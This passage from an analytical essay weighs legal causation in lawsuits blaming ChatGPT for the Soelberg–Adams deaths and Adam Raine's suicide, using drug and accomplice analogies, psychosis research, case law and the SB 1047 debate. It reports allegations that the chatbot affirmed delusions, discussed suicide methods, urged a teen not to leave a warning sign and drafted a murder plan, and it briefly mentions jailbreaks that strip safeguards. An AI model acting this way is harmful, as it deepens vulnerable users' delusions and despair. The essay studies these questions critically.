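The bank's case has moved slowly. San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) grouped it with 11 other suits in February, against the bank's wishes. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the group had reached 33 suits by December and that the parties were still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product, subject to the stricter law on defects, or a service, as OpenAI maintains. By early December 2026, news outlets had reported no ruling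 on what caused either death.

### Why a drug fits better than a gun

Latour thought that a gun changes the person who holds it. Some drugs can change a person in a way that buying a gun doesn't, such as by making him believe that his mother is poisoning him.

A delusion of that kind undermines both halves of the "free and informed act" defence. A man who wrongly thinks that his mother wants to kill him is badly misinformed about the situation he is acting in, and may believe that he is defending himself. If illness has also taken away his ability to check the belief, he is less free than he looks. For an act to break the chain back to the defendant, the law also requires a motive that the defendant did not supply, and the bank alleges that ChatGPT supplied much of this one. (Whether a suicide breaks the chain is a further question.)

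Criminal law treats drugged people differently depending on how they came to take the drug. Someone who commits a crime while intoxicated may have a defence if a stranger spiked his drink, but usually has none if he got drunk on purpose. Soelberg falls between the two. He chose to use ChatGPT, but he had no obvious reason to expect that a program for answering questions could make him more paranoid, so both estates complain about missing warnings as well as the design.

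*The case for treating adults as adults*, an article by the free-speech group FIRE about an earlier wave of lawsuits, rejects this approach. It argues that adults decide what to ask a chatbot and what to do with the answer, and that when someone chooses to read or listen to something and it disturbs his mind, courts have traditionally not made the speaker pay. It warns that if the plaintiffs win, companies will have to treat every adult as though they were "on suicide watch".

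That would be a serious loss, since many sane people want to talk to a chatbot about conspiracies, religion or spies. But the argument assumes the user can judge what he reads, and the estates say Soelberg could not. It also concerns people who choose to listen, whereas Adams, according to her estate, never used ChatGPT and did not know what it was telling her son.

### Several causes at once

The chatbot and the illness can both be to blame, although people often ask which one was. In 1976 the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman proposed a model in which several causes act together to produce a disease. A *sufficient cause* is a set of conditions that together make the disease inevitable, and each condition in it is a *component cause*, without which that set would not produce the disease. The same disease can have several sufficient causes, and a component that belongs to all of them is a *necessary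 cause*. The model is close to Mackie's analysis of forest fires.

Psychosis is a state in which people lose touch with reality, often through delusions or hallucinations. Most cannabis users never become psychotic, and many psychotic people have never used cannabis, so the drug is neither sufficient nor necessary for psychosis, but it could still be a component cause. Marta Di Forti and colleagues (2019) compared 901 patients having a first episode of psychosis with 1,237 other people at 11 sites in Europe and Brazil. The odds of psychosis were 3.2 times as high for daily users as for people who had never used cannabis, and 4.8 times as high for daily users of strong varieties.

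The table shows how the model would apply to 100 people who become psychotic. The sets and numbers are invented.

| Sufficient cause | People who fall ill this way |
|---|---|
| Inherited vulnerability + lack of sleep + heavy cannabis use | 20 |
| Inherited vulnerability + lack of sleep + childhood abuse | 30 |
| Inherited vulnerability + other factors | 50 |

If nobody had used cannabis, 20 of these people would have stayed well, assuming nothing else would have made them ill. Enough sleep would have kept 50 well, and without the inherited vulnerability all 100 would have stayed well. Those shares add up to 170%. The total can exceed 100% because each person in the first row needed all three factors and is counted under each. For the same reason, it is wrong to say that cannabis did a fifth of the damage. It was a but-for cause of illness in 20 people and made no difference to the other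 80.

The number of people a drug harms also depends on how common the other components are. If twice as many cannabis users had the vulnerability and slept badly, cannabis of the same strength would produce about twice as many cases. A company with hundreds of millions of users should expect even rare combinations to occur among them.

Months of conversation with a chatbot that agrees with everything could take the place of cannabis in the first row. Soelberg's earlier illness, his drinking and ChatGPT may all have been components of his final state, so showing that he was already unwell doesn't show that ChatGPT made no difference. The federal complaint describes him as "more than ready to believe" what ChatGPT told him. That readiness is no excuse under the maxim that a wrongdoer takes his victim as he finds him, but it does make it harder to show that he would have stayed well without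 ChatGPT.

The bank may have an easier task. Most people with delusions never hurt anyone, so her son's illness alone does not explain Adams's death. He probably also had to believe that she in particular was his enemy. The bank alleges that ChatGPT "put a target on the back" of his mother. If Soelberg would have been paranoid without ChatGPT, but not about her, then ChatGPT was a but-for cause of her death even though it did not cause his illness.

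### What the research shows

Lawyers for several other plaintiffs told San Francisco Superior Court that chatbots "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users". Their memorandum gives no source for that sentence, and the footnote to the next one cites a pilot study of chatbots for young cancer patients. They then make the weaker claim that chatbots may worsen existing mental illness or contribute to new illness. The research so far is more relevant to the weaker claim, but most of it cannot establish that claim either.

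The clearest results come from testing the models. In *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), Joshua Au Yeung and colleagues wrote 16 conversations in which an imaginary user becomes steadily more delusional over 12 messages, and tried them on eight models. They scored each reply from 0, for bringing the user back to reality, to 2, for amplifying the delusion. The average was 0.91. In 51 of the 128 conversations, the model never suggested getting help or took any other safety step. Some models did much better than others. They are all old now, but they date from roughly the period when Soelberg was using ChatGPT. The study shows that models of that period often went along with delusions, but it doesn't show how this affects people, because the users were imaginary.

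In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Jared Moore and colleagues studied 391,562 messages from actual conversations between chatbots and 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and the chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. Since the researchers recruited people who had already reported harm, these percentages can't be applied to ordinary users.

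In a case report, Joseph Pierre and colleagues (2025) describe a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot, whose replies included "You're not crazy." She had also been sleeping badly and taking prescribed stimulants. She recovered in hospital on antipsychotic medicine, but three months later, after she had stopped the medicine and gone back to the stimulants and the chatbot, she fell ill again. Her case fits Rothman's model well, but the factors came and went together, so we can't tell which of them mattered.

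In a larger Danish study, Søren Østergaard, a psychiatrist who had warned of the danger in 2023, and his colleagues searched the psychiatric records of nearly 54,000 patients for mentions of chatbots. They found 38 patients whose chatbot use might have harmed them, most often by worsening delusions. The true number could be much higher, because doctors don't usually ask patients about chatbots. It could also be lower, since a note that a patient talked to ChatGPT about his delusions doesn't establish that ChatGPT made them worse.

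AI companies have the best data on how common such conversations are. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Based on the 700 million weekly users it had claimed that August, that would be about 490,000 people. Researchers at Anthropic analysed 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot, Claude, and reported in January 2026 that about one in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. They did not follow the users to see who became ill.

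### What the case reports can't establish

ChatGPT's 700 million users will include many people with psychosis whatever they do online, so OpenAI's figure may be less alarming than it sounds. Studies from several countries suggest that about 27 people in 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder for the first time each year. At that rate, about 189,000 of those users would do so in a year even if chatbots had no effect. Some of them would talk to ChatGPT about their delusions, and a few of those conversations would be terrible to read.

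A second problem is that people who are becoming ill may use chatbots more. They often sleep badly, withdraw from friends and want to discuss ideas that nobody around them will listen to, and a chatbot is available all night. Suppose that 100 people in a group of 10,000 are going to become psychotic whatever happens. As they fall ill, 60 of them start using a chatbot heavily, compared with 990 of the 9,900 who stay well. A researcher who later studies the group will find psychosis in 60 of 1,050 heavy users (5.7%) and in 40 of 8,950 others (0.4%). Heavy users will be about 13 times as likely to be psychotic, even though the chatbot caused none of the cases.

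Research on cannabis faced the same problem. A study that followed New Zealanders from birth found that those who had used cannabis by age 15 had 4.5 times the odds of a schizophrenia-like disorder at 26. When the researchers allowed for psychotic symptoms that some children already had at 11, the ratio fell to 3.1 and was no longer statistically significant. Scientists have also produced brief psychotic symptoms in healthy volunteers by giving them the main active ingredient of cannabis, but it would be hard to justify an experiment in which a chatbot tries to make people deluded.

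OpenAI's changes to ChatGPT might offer a partial substitute. In April 2025 the company released an update that proved too flattering and withdrew it within days, and in August it replaced GPT-4o, the model Soelberg had used, with a less flattering one. If hospital admissions involving chatbots rose and fell with such changes, coincidence would be an unlikely explanation. But the April update may have been available too briefly for any effect to be detected, and the August change came just as newspaper coverage was making doctors more likely to ask about chatbots.

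This gap matters in court. People who sue over a drug generally have to prove both that it can cause the illness and that it did so in their own case. If epidemiologists know the relative risk (RR), meaning the risk with the drug divided by the risk without it, they can estimate the chance that it caused a particular user's illness:

probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

If we treat Di Forti's odds ratio of 3.2 as a relative risk and assume that cannabis explains all of the difference, the probability that cannabis caused a daily user's psychosis is 2.2/3.2, or 69%. Some American courts have treated a relative risk above 2, which gives a probability above 50%, as a rough test of "more likely than not". The formula can give too low a figure because it may miss people whom the drug made ill earlier than they would otherwise have been. Nobody has a reliable relative risk for chatbots.

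The estates can still try to prove their cases from the chat logs. If Soelberg had no suspicions about the printer until ChatGPT raised them, a jury could reasonably conclude that ChatGPT gave him the idea, regardless of how chatbots affect people on average. If he had been complaining about his mother for years, the bank's case would be much weaker.

### Where the drug comparison fails

The table below compares a seller of a drug that can trigger psychosis with OpenAI on the seven questions. The last column includes allegations that no court has tested.

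| Question | Seller of the drug | OpenAI in the Soelberg suits |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Would the harm have happened anyway? | Sometimes, in a vulnerable user | Unknown |
| 2. Did a free and informed act come between? | Only partly, if the user was psychotic | Only partly, on the estates' account |
| 3. What did the maker or seller know? | The general risk | In dispute; the estates say it ignored known risks |
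| 4. Was the help general or fitted to a plan? | General | Fitted to his beliefs, though apparently not to any plan |
| 5. Was there control afterwards? | Almost none | It could change the model or close his account |
| 6. Did it change the user's judgement or will? | Yes, chemically | Allegedly, by agreeing with him and adding new suspicions |
| 7. Did it fail, or work as designed? | It worked | In dispute |

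The two columns match fairly well on the second and sixth questions, which are the reason for the comparison, and differ most on the fourth and fifth.

The reasons for the sixth answer also differ between drugs and chatbots. A drug acts on the brain whatever the user believes, whereas a chatbot works through words, which a user can doubt or ignore. That helps OpenAI, because we normally hold adults responsible for what they choose to believe, and the law protects speech in a way that it doesn't protect chemicals. But a chatbot can also tell a man that the printer is spying on him, or issue a report saying that he is sane, whereas cannabis might make him suspicious but can't do either of those things.

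In that respect a chatbot is more like a person who shares someone's delusion. In 1877 the French psychiatrists Charles Lasègue and Jules Falret described *folie à deux*, "madness of two", in which somebody close to a deluded person comes to share the delusions. In Soelberg's case, the suits suggest, the delusions went back and forth. He told ChatGPT his suspicions, and it returned them "with greater authority", in Lyons's words, and added some of its own. The comparison is limited because nobody has shown that ChatGPT believed any of them.

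A suit filed in November 2026 combines this complaint with an accusation of complicity. According to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, the suit alleges that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusion that her husband was abusive, then wrote her a "personalized plan" for murdering him and getting away with it. If that is true, we would need the drug analogy to explain why she wanted to kill him and the accomplice analogy to explain how ChatGPT helped.

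Chatbots also adapt to each person, while a pill is the same for every patient. The estates say that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations helped it build on what Soelberg had already told it. This adaptation makes testing harder, because a company can't test every conversation in advance the way a drug maker can test a dose. It also makes it harder to argue that the company merely released a product and a few unlucky people reacted badly. Soelberg was typing his delusions to ChatGPT, whereas a drug maker can't tell which patient is starting to hallucinate.

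The maker can also change a chatbot overnight. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o on 7 August 2025, days after the deaths, without having to recall anything from people's homes, as a drug maker would. It can also act against a single user. In another San Francisco suit, a woman said that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, OpenAI suspended his account, and a judge ordered the company to give her lawyers his chat logs.

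A drug's ability to cause psychosis may be inseparable from the effect people take it for, but a chatbot can probably do what people use it for without agreeing with paranoid users. In 2024, Thomas Costello and colleagues published an experiment in which 2,190 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with a model instructed to argue against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Believing in a conspiracy theory is not a psychotic illness, and arguing with a psychotic person can go badly. But the experiment makes it harder for a developer to claim that nobody could have built a chatbot that disagrees with its users.

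## The death of Adam Raine: misuse, vulnerability and encouragement

Adam Raine, a Californian high-school student, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged 16, after months of conversation with ChatGPT. His parents don't claim that he was deluded, as Soelberg was, so OpenAI has more room to argue that he made his own choice. But he was a minor in despair, and his parents say that ChatGPT encouraged him. (Anyone in the United States who is thinking about suicide can call or text 988 at any hour.)

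### The complaint and the answer

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco in August 2025. In *Raine v. OpenAI, Complaint* (2025), they say their son started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was soon telling it about his loneliness and anxiety. In December he told it he found the thought of suicide calming. They allege that over the next few months ChatGPT answered his questions about methods, told him he did not owe his parents his survival and offered to draft a suicide note. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign in his room so that somebody would try to stop him, it allegedly urged him not to leave one.

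The parents blame the design of GPT-4o. They say OpenAI designed it to remember intimate details, seem human and affirm whatever users felt, because emotional reliance would win the company customers. In their words, ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed". They bring seven claims, including defective design and failure to warn.

OpenAI answered in November 2025 that the death was "a tragedy" but "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

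| Subject | The Raines | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier state of mind | An optimistic teenager whose decline followed his use of ChatGPT | He reported recurring suicidal thoughts from several years before he used it |
| Getting help | ChatGPT drew him away from his family, and only sometimes added "perfunctory" crisis resources | It pointed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times |
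| Other people | ChatGPT took their place | He said he had repeatedly reached out to people, including some he trusted |
| How he used it | As millions of teenagers do | Against terms that ban asking for advice on suicide or self-harm |

Much of this is compatible, since ChatGPT could have referred him to help 100 times and encouraged him on other occasions. OpenAI's answer also leaves more room for shared causes than its headline denial suggests. TechSpot quotes OpenAI as saying that the harm was "caused or contributed to", "in whole or in part", by Adam's misuse of ChatGPT. If his misuse was only part of the cause, something else also contributed. Defendants often plead inconsistent defences, so this wording isn't a confession, and we have to test each defence separately.

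### Where the case stands

No court has yet decided what caused Adam's death. The Raines' suit is in the same San Francisco Superior Court group as the one brought by Suzanne Adams's estate. OpenAI wanted the suits grouped, and the Raines opposed it. The court paused all the suits until a judge took charge, and the San Francisco Focal reports that the judge is now Ethan Schulman. In July, plaintiffs' lawyers said the number of suits could soon reach 50 or more, according to Swift (2026) in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. There were 33 by December. Swift expects the litigation to last for years.

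*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the Florida suit against Character.AI over a 14-year-old's suicide, got further. Judge Anne Conway let most of it go ahead in May 2025. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) explains that she treated the chatbot as a product because the boy's mother, Megan Garcia, was suing over specific design features. She accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but was not prepared to hold that a chatbot's output is protected speech. In July 2025 she refused to let the company appeal immediately.

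The case ended without a trial when Character.AI settled (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). In January 2026 the company and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families on terms they did not publish. The ruling helps the Raines because they too complain about design features, such as memory and flattery. It does not help them prove causation, because the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true and no jury ever tested them.

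### "For several years before he ever used ChatGPT"

OpenAI points out that Adam told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that went back several years. To support the claim that his death was "not caused by ChatGPT", this history would have to show that he would have died when he did without ChatGPT. It is relevant evidence, but it doesn't show that.

About a fifth of American high-school students said in a 2023 government survey that they had seriously considered suicide in the past year. About 1 in 10,000 Americans aged 15 to 19 die by suicide each year. Even if everyone who died came from that fifth, 1,999 out of every 2,000 teenagers with suicidal thoughts would survive the year. Such thoughts raise the risk of suicide, but something else nearly always has to happen as well. By OpenAI's own account, Adam had had them for years, so they look like what Rothman would call a component cause of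 his death.

The same reasoning also counts against the Raines. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that more than a million people a week had conversations with ChatGPT that showed signs of suicidal planning or intent. Nearly all of them survive the week too, and some probably get useful support. Adam's parents say he declined after he started confiding in ChatGPT, but teenagers also become depressed for other reasons, and a boy who is getting worse may confide in a chatbot more. The full logs would be better evidence than either set of statistics, especially if they show who first raised each idea and what Adam did after each reply.

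A suit filed in October 2026 makes the opposite claim about vulnerability. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. According to The San Francisco Focal, his father says the family had not been worried about him using ChatGPT, and alleges that it introduced dark philosophical ideas unprompted after the boy mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius. If that is right, it is harder for OpenAI to point to an earlier problem, although parents don't always know when a child is unhappy.

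Under the law, a defendant takes the victim as found, even if the victim had an earlier problem. The classic American case is *Vosburg v. Putney* (1891), in which a Wisconsin schoolboy lightly kicked a classmate on the shin. The classmate, who had injured that leg some weeks earlier, lost the use of it. The court held that a wrongdoer is liable for all the harm he causes, including harm he could not have foreseen. So OpenAI can't defend itself by arguing that a less troubled teenager would have been fine.

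The rule applies only after the injured person has shown that the defendant did something wrong and that it caused some harm. If the boy's leg had been about to fail anyway, the kick would have done him little harm, and the kicker would have owed him little. OpenAI can therefore still use Adam's history to argue that ChatGPT made no difference, or that the Raines should get less money.

OpenAI is in one respect worse placed than the boy who kicked, because he didn't know that his classmate's leg was injured, whereas Adam told ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts. We owe someone more care once we have been warned that he is fragile, so the history that OpenAI cites to dispute causation also makes the harm easier to foresee.

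### More than 100 referrals

The Raines don't deny that ChatGPT offered Adam crisis resources, but they say it sometimes did so and then kept answering when he asked for more. We can't judge whether this was a good response by counting referrals, because a friend who tells you to see a doctor and then helps you hide your symptoms has partly undone his own advice. A hundred referrals would be good evidence that OpenAI tried to build a chatbot that helps people in danger, but weaker evidence that it succeeded with Adam.

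OpenAI also says, in MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), that Adam told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to "trusted persons in his life". Other people may therefore have had a chance to save him, but as with Sartorio's two workers, one failure doesn't excuse another. The claim also makes the referrals look less useful, because telling a boy again to talk to people he trusts is unlikely to achieve much once he has said that he tried.

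Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports the argument by Adam Raine's parents that OpenAI could identify and stop dangerous conversations, as it already did when users asked for copyrighted material. That shows OpenAI knew how to make ChatGPT stop. But it is easier to recognise a song lyric than to judge a teenager's state of mind, and ending the conversation might have left Adam alone at the worst moment. A more defensible standard is that ChatGPT should have refused to discuss suicide methods, kept talking about getting help and never advised him to hide anything from his family. In September 2025, five months after his death, OpenAI began offering parents alerts about signs of acute distress, but only if parents and teenagers link their accounts.

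### The misuse defence

TechSpot quotes OpenAI as attributing the death to Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. The company's terms of use forbid asking for advice about suicide or self-harm and say that users will not rely on ChatGPT as their only source of truth.

Product law excuses makers from some misuse, but the maker usually has to show that it could not reasonably have expected that misuse. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a federal appeals court held that car makers must take reasonable care to protect people in a crash, because crashes are a predictable result of driving even though they are not a car's intended use. Under California's standard jury instruction, a maker that relies on misuse as a complete defence has to prove that the use was so "highly extraordinary" that it was not reasonably foreseeable, and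 that it should count as the sole cause of the harm.

OpenAI will struggle to meet that standard. It had evidently thought of this use, since it had a rule against discussing suicide and had trained ChatGPT to respond to suicidal users with crisis resources. Those safeguards are meant for the same people who break the rule, so citing the rule against Adam seems a weak defence.

OpenAI told the public that teenagers could use ChatGPT, so a teenager's distress is even harder to call unforeseeable. That message is one target of the suits that eight state attorneys general filed on 14 October 2026. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits that share lawyers and long passages of text. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe without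 good grounds, especially when addressing parents. They cite suicides, violence, delusions and bad medical advice, and say the "12+" and "13+" age ratings that OpenAI claimed for its app helped create a false impression of safety. They also accuse OpenAI of designing flattering, humanlike chatbots to make users dependent, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

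These suits are mostly about what OpenAI told the public, so even eight victories might not help the Raines much on causation.

Foreseeable misuse can still reduce what a maker pays. California lets a jury divide responsibility by percentage, so if the jury assigned 30% to Adam and the rest to OpenAI, his parents would recover 70% of their damages. The jury would judge Adam by what we can expect of a 16-year-old, not of an adult. Shared responsibility is the natural reading of "in part", and it is a much more modest defence than "not caused by ChatGPT".

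OpenAI says that Adam misused ChatGPT, and the Raines say that it worked as designed, so neither side blames a malfunction. But nobody at OpenAI wrote the replies Adam received. The National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the rival company Anthropic, as saying that developers don't know precisely why their models produce some words rather than others. "As designed" therefore has to refer to choices OpenAI made, such as the memory, the agreeable manner and the amount of safety testing. The Raines need to show that those choices made the worst replies likely, which requires evidence about how OpenAI trained and tested the model.

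### When suicide breaks the chain

Judges traditionally treated suicide as an intervening act that relieved everyone else of liability, because the person who died had chosen it. But the choice of a person in a suicidal crisis is often far from free and informed (the second of the seven questions), and courts have made exceptions.

Courts can hold a defendant liable for a suicide when the defendant's wrong produced the state of mind that led to it. *Tate v. Canonica* (1960) concerned a man who killed himself after other people allegedly threatened and harassed him. A California appeals court said that anyone who intentionally causes serious mental distress can be liable for a suicide if the distress was a substantial factor in it. If the defendant was merely negligent, the negligence must have left the person with an uncontrollable impulse to kill himself. The Raines don't say that OpenAI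 wanted their son to suffer, so this distinction could weaken their case. They would probably answer that they are suing over a defective product and that his suicide was the danger its safeguards should have prevented.

Courts make another exception for hospitals and jails, which are responsible for the people in them. A hospital that carelessly leaves a suicidal patient unwatched can't use his suicide as an excuse, since preventing it was the hospital's job.

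OpenAI can reply that a chatbot is not a hospital, and it has a good precedent in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). Kenneth Nally killed himself at 24 after pastors at a Californian church counselled him, and his parents argued that the pastors should have referred him to professionals. California's Supreme Court ruled that counsellors who aren't therapists have no such duty, even if they can foresee the danger. The court worried that liability would discourage people from offering help. Similarly, a developer that feared lawsuits might make its chatbot refuse to talk to anyone who sounds sad.

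Unlike Nally, Adam Raine was a minor. Nally's parents complained that the pastors had done too little, and the Raines complain about what ChatGPT actively did as well. Maryland's highest court showed how much age can matter in *Eisel v. Board of Education* (1991). Two school counsellors had heard that Nicole Eisel, who was 13, intended to kill herself. She denied it when they questioned her, and they did not tell her parents. The court let her father sue because school counsellors who have warning of a pupil's suicide must take reasonable steps to prevent it, such as telling a parent.

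There are two good reasons to treat minors differently from adults. Teenagers tend to be more impulsive and easier to influence, so we have less reason to treat their decisions as final. Someone can also usually tell a teenager's parent or guardian without breaching an adult's right to privacy. Both reasons hold even if teenagers can make some choices for themselves, and a jury may well treat a 16-year-old differently from a child of 10.

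California also makes it a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide, whatever the person's age. Lawyers for other families cited that law when they asked San Francisco Superior Court to group the cases. The law would make little sense if a suicide always cancelled the responsibility of those who encouraged it. But its requirement that the act be deliberate is a serious obstacle to using it against OpenAI, for the same reasons that weaken Uthmeier's "if it were a person" argument.

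### A substantial factor

The Raines will have to convince a jury that ChatGPT was a "substantial factor" in their son's death. California's standard instruction describes this as a factor that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. Conduct usually fails the test if the same harm would have happened without it, so the but-for test is still part of the definition. (There is an exception for two causes that were each enough on their own.)

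The state's Supreme Court chose this wording over the older "proximate cause" instruction in *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), after a 12-year-old boy who could not swim drowned during a trip to a lake with another family. The jury had found the adults careless but decided this was not a proximate cause of his death. The court thought jurors could easily take "proximate" to mean the nearest cause in time or space. The nearest cause of a suicide is always the person's own act, so jurors who made that mistake would excuse everyone else without considering their conduct.

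*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a Minnesota law journal article, predicts that negligence suits over chatbots will probably be decided on causation and depend heavily on the facts. In the Raines' case, the jury may have to consider several kinds of conduct and decide separately for each whether Adam would have died without it.

Adam could have found the chatbot's information about methods elsewhere, but this doesn't show that he would have used it. Public-health researchers have found that many people in crisis do not switch to another method when one becomes harder to get at, so an obstacle or a delay can save a life.

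The alleged encouragement is harder to test. We would have to imagine how he would have felt after months of different conversations, and a hopeless person may take almost anything as confirming his hopelessness. The Raines' best evidence of encouragement may be the times when he expressed a reason to live and ChatGPT argued against it.

The Raines' clearest causal argument is that ChatGPT allegedly advised Adam not to leave a sign for his family. He had said that he wanted somebody to stop him, and if his parents had found the sign, they would almost certainly have tried. The Raines would still have to show that he would have left it if ChatGPT had answered differently, and that they would have seen it in time. But they would only need to prove that ChatGPT helped to prevent a rescue, not that it gave him the wish to die.

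### Words alone: *Commonwealth v. Carter*

The closest human case is probably that of Michelle Carter, whom a Massachusetts judge convicted of involuntary manslaughter for what she said to her boyfriend, Conrad Roy, who died by suicide in July 2014. Roy was 18. Carter was 17 and miles away, and the two had communicated mostly by text message and telephone. At first she urged him to get professional help, but in the days before his death she pressed him to go through with his plan. When he began, became frightened and stopped, she told him over the telephone to continue. She did not call the police or his family.

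The trial judge found that Carter caused Roy's death by telling him to resume his suicide attempt and then doing nothing to save him. He did not convict her for her earlier messages because, he reasoned, Roy had broken the chain of causation when he stopped. In *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), the state's highest court upheld the conviction, rejecting her free-speech defence and accepting that her pressure had overcome the will of a vulnerable young man.

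| Question | Michelle Carter | OpenAI, on the Raines' account |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Would the harm have happened anyway? | Not then, the court found, because he had stopped | No, though OpenAI points to his earlier suicidal thoughts |
| 2. Did a free and informed act come between? | Not a free enough one | No; he was 16 and in distress |
| 3. What did she or the company know? | That he was in the middle of an attempt | Its systems tracked his decline |
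| 4. Was the help general or fitted to a plan? | Fitted | Fitted |
| 5. Was there control afterwards? | She could have called for help | It could have stopped the conversations |
| 6. Did it change his judgement or will? | Yes, by pressure | Yes, by affirming his despair and isolating him |
| 7. Did it fail, or work as designed? | Does not apply | It worked as designed |

Two parts of the ruling apply well here. First, words alone can be a legal cause of a suicide, even though the person who dies performs the last act. Second, Carter's earlier advice to get help did not absolve her, so 100 referrals do not necessarily settle the matter.

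The causal finding against Carter applies less well to ChatGPT. It depended on one order at one moment, after Roy had changed his mind. In the messages that the Raines put at the front of their complaint, ChatGPT affirms and assists but does not command, which is closer to Carter's earlier messages, on which the judge did not rely. But the Raines have better records, because ChatGPT's side of the conversation is in writing. Nobody recorded Carter's telephone call, and the court relied largely on what she later told a friend about it.

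Carter was also guilty partly because she knew the danger and disregarded it. ChatGPT is not a defendant, and no one has shown that anybody at OpenAI was following Adam's conversations. But his parents are suing for damages, and their product claims don't require a guilty mind. The comparison can also understate OpenAI's responsibility, because Carter was a teenager with psychiatric problems, while the company had months to decide how its chatbot should respond to a suicidal child.

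Other courts have protected such speech more than Massachusetts did. In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), Minnesota's Supreme Court heard the case of a man who had posed online as a suicidal nurse and urged strangers to kill themselves. It ruled that the state's ban on encouraging or advising suicide violated free speech, but it upheld the ban on assisting suicide and said that telling someone how to do it can count as assistance. If a California court drew the same line in a civil case, the Raines' claims about ChatGPT's answers on methods would be safer than their claims about its encouragement.

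## The electric motor: the argument over California's SB 1047

Each of the suits against OpenAI began after someone was harmed. With a 2024 bill called SB 1047, California's legislature tried to define AI developers' duties to the public before a catastrophe happened. With no victims or chat logs to argue about, both sides relied heavily on analogies. The best known compares an AI model to an electric motor, which can drive a blender or a guided bomb.

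### What the bill would have required

State senator Scott Wiener's bill applied only to the most expensive models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and over $100 million to train, and versions of those models that someone had spent over $10 million modifying. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* points out that this exempted small start-ups and academics.

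The bill aimed to prevent four kinds of "critical harm". The first was mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second was mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The third was harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does what would be a crime if a person did it. The fourth was any other harm of comparable severity. Before training a model, the developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, and take reasonable care to prevent that. The developer could not have released a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

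The state's Attorney General would have had to show that a developer broke one of these rules; a catastrophe alone would not have made it liable. The heaviest penalties would have applied if the breach caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. These were capped at 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that took $100 million of computing, the caps would have been $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could also have sought damages and a court order. To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its safety plan, whether it followed the plan, how the plan compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks.

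The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, so it would have written Elizabeth Nolan Brown's main defence of ChatGPT in the Florida case into law. It also left other laws unchanged, so a family like the Raines could have sued for negligence or a defective product, as they can now.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) objected that the bill ignored whether a system is used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions, which is close to the argument from the motor. But it also objected that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous as the ones the bill covered. Someone who thinks the state shouldn't regulate models at all couldn't consistently make this second objection, because it implies that the bill regulated too few.

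### The argument from the motor

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, attacked the bill in TIME magazine shortly after the state assembly passed it. He had made the same comparison that summer in a letter to his readers, *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024). His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A general-purpose technology, such as a motor, has countless uses, and far more of them are good than bad.
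2. Its maker can't guarantee that nobody will use it to do harm.
3. It is unreasonable to hold a maker liable for harm it can't rule out.
4. Whether such a technology is safe depends mostly on what people do with it.
5. An AI model is a general-purpose technology.
6. So lawmakers should regulate the uses of AI, and should not make developers liable for what others do with their models.

Good uses of AI far outnumber bad ones, but the count matters less than the size of the harm. The benefits of a million working blenders partly make up for a burnt kitchen, but they would not obviously make up for an epidemic, and SB 1047 addressed harms on that scale.

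It is also true that the maker can't give a guarantee. Ng points out in his letter that nobody knew how to stop people from retraining a published model to remove its safeguards, and that users kept finding "jailbreaks", tricks that make even a company's own closely guarded model give harmful answers. The argument is weak where it concludes that a maker who can't rule out harm shouldn't be liable for it.

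### A guarantee or reasonable care

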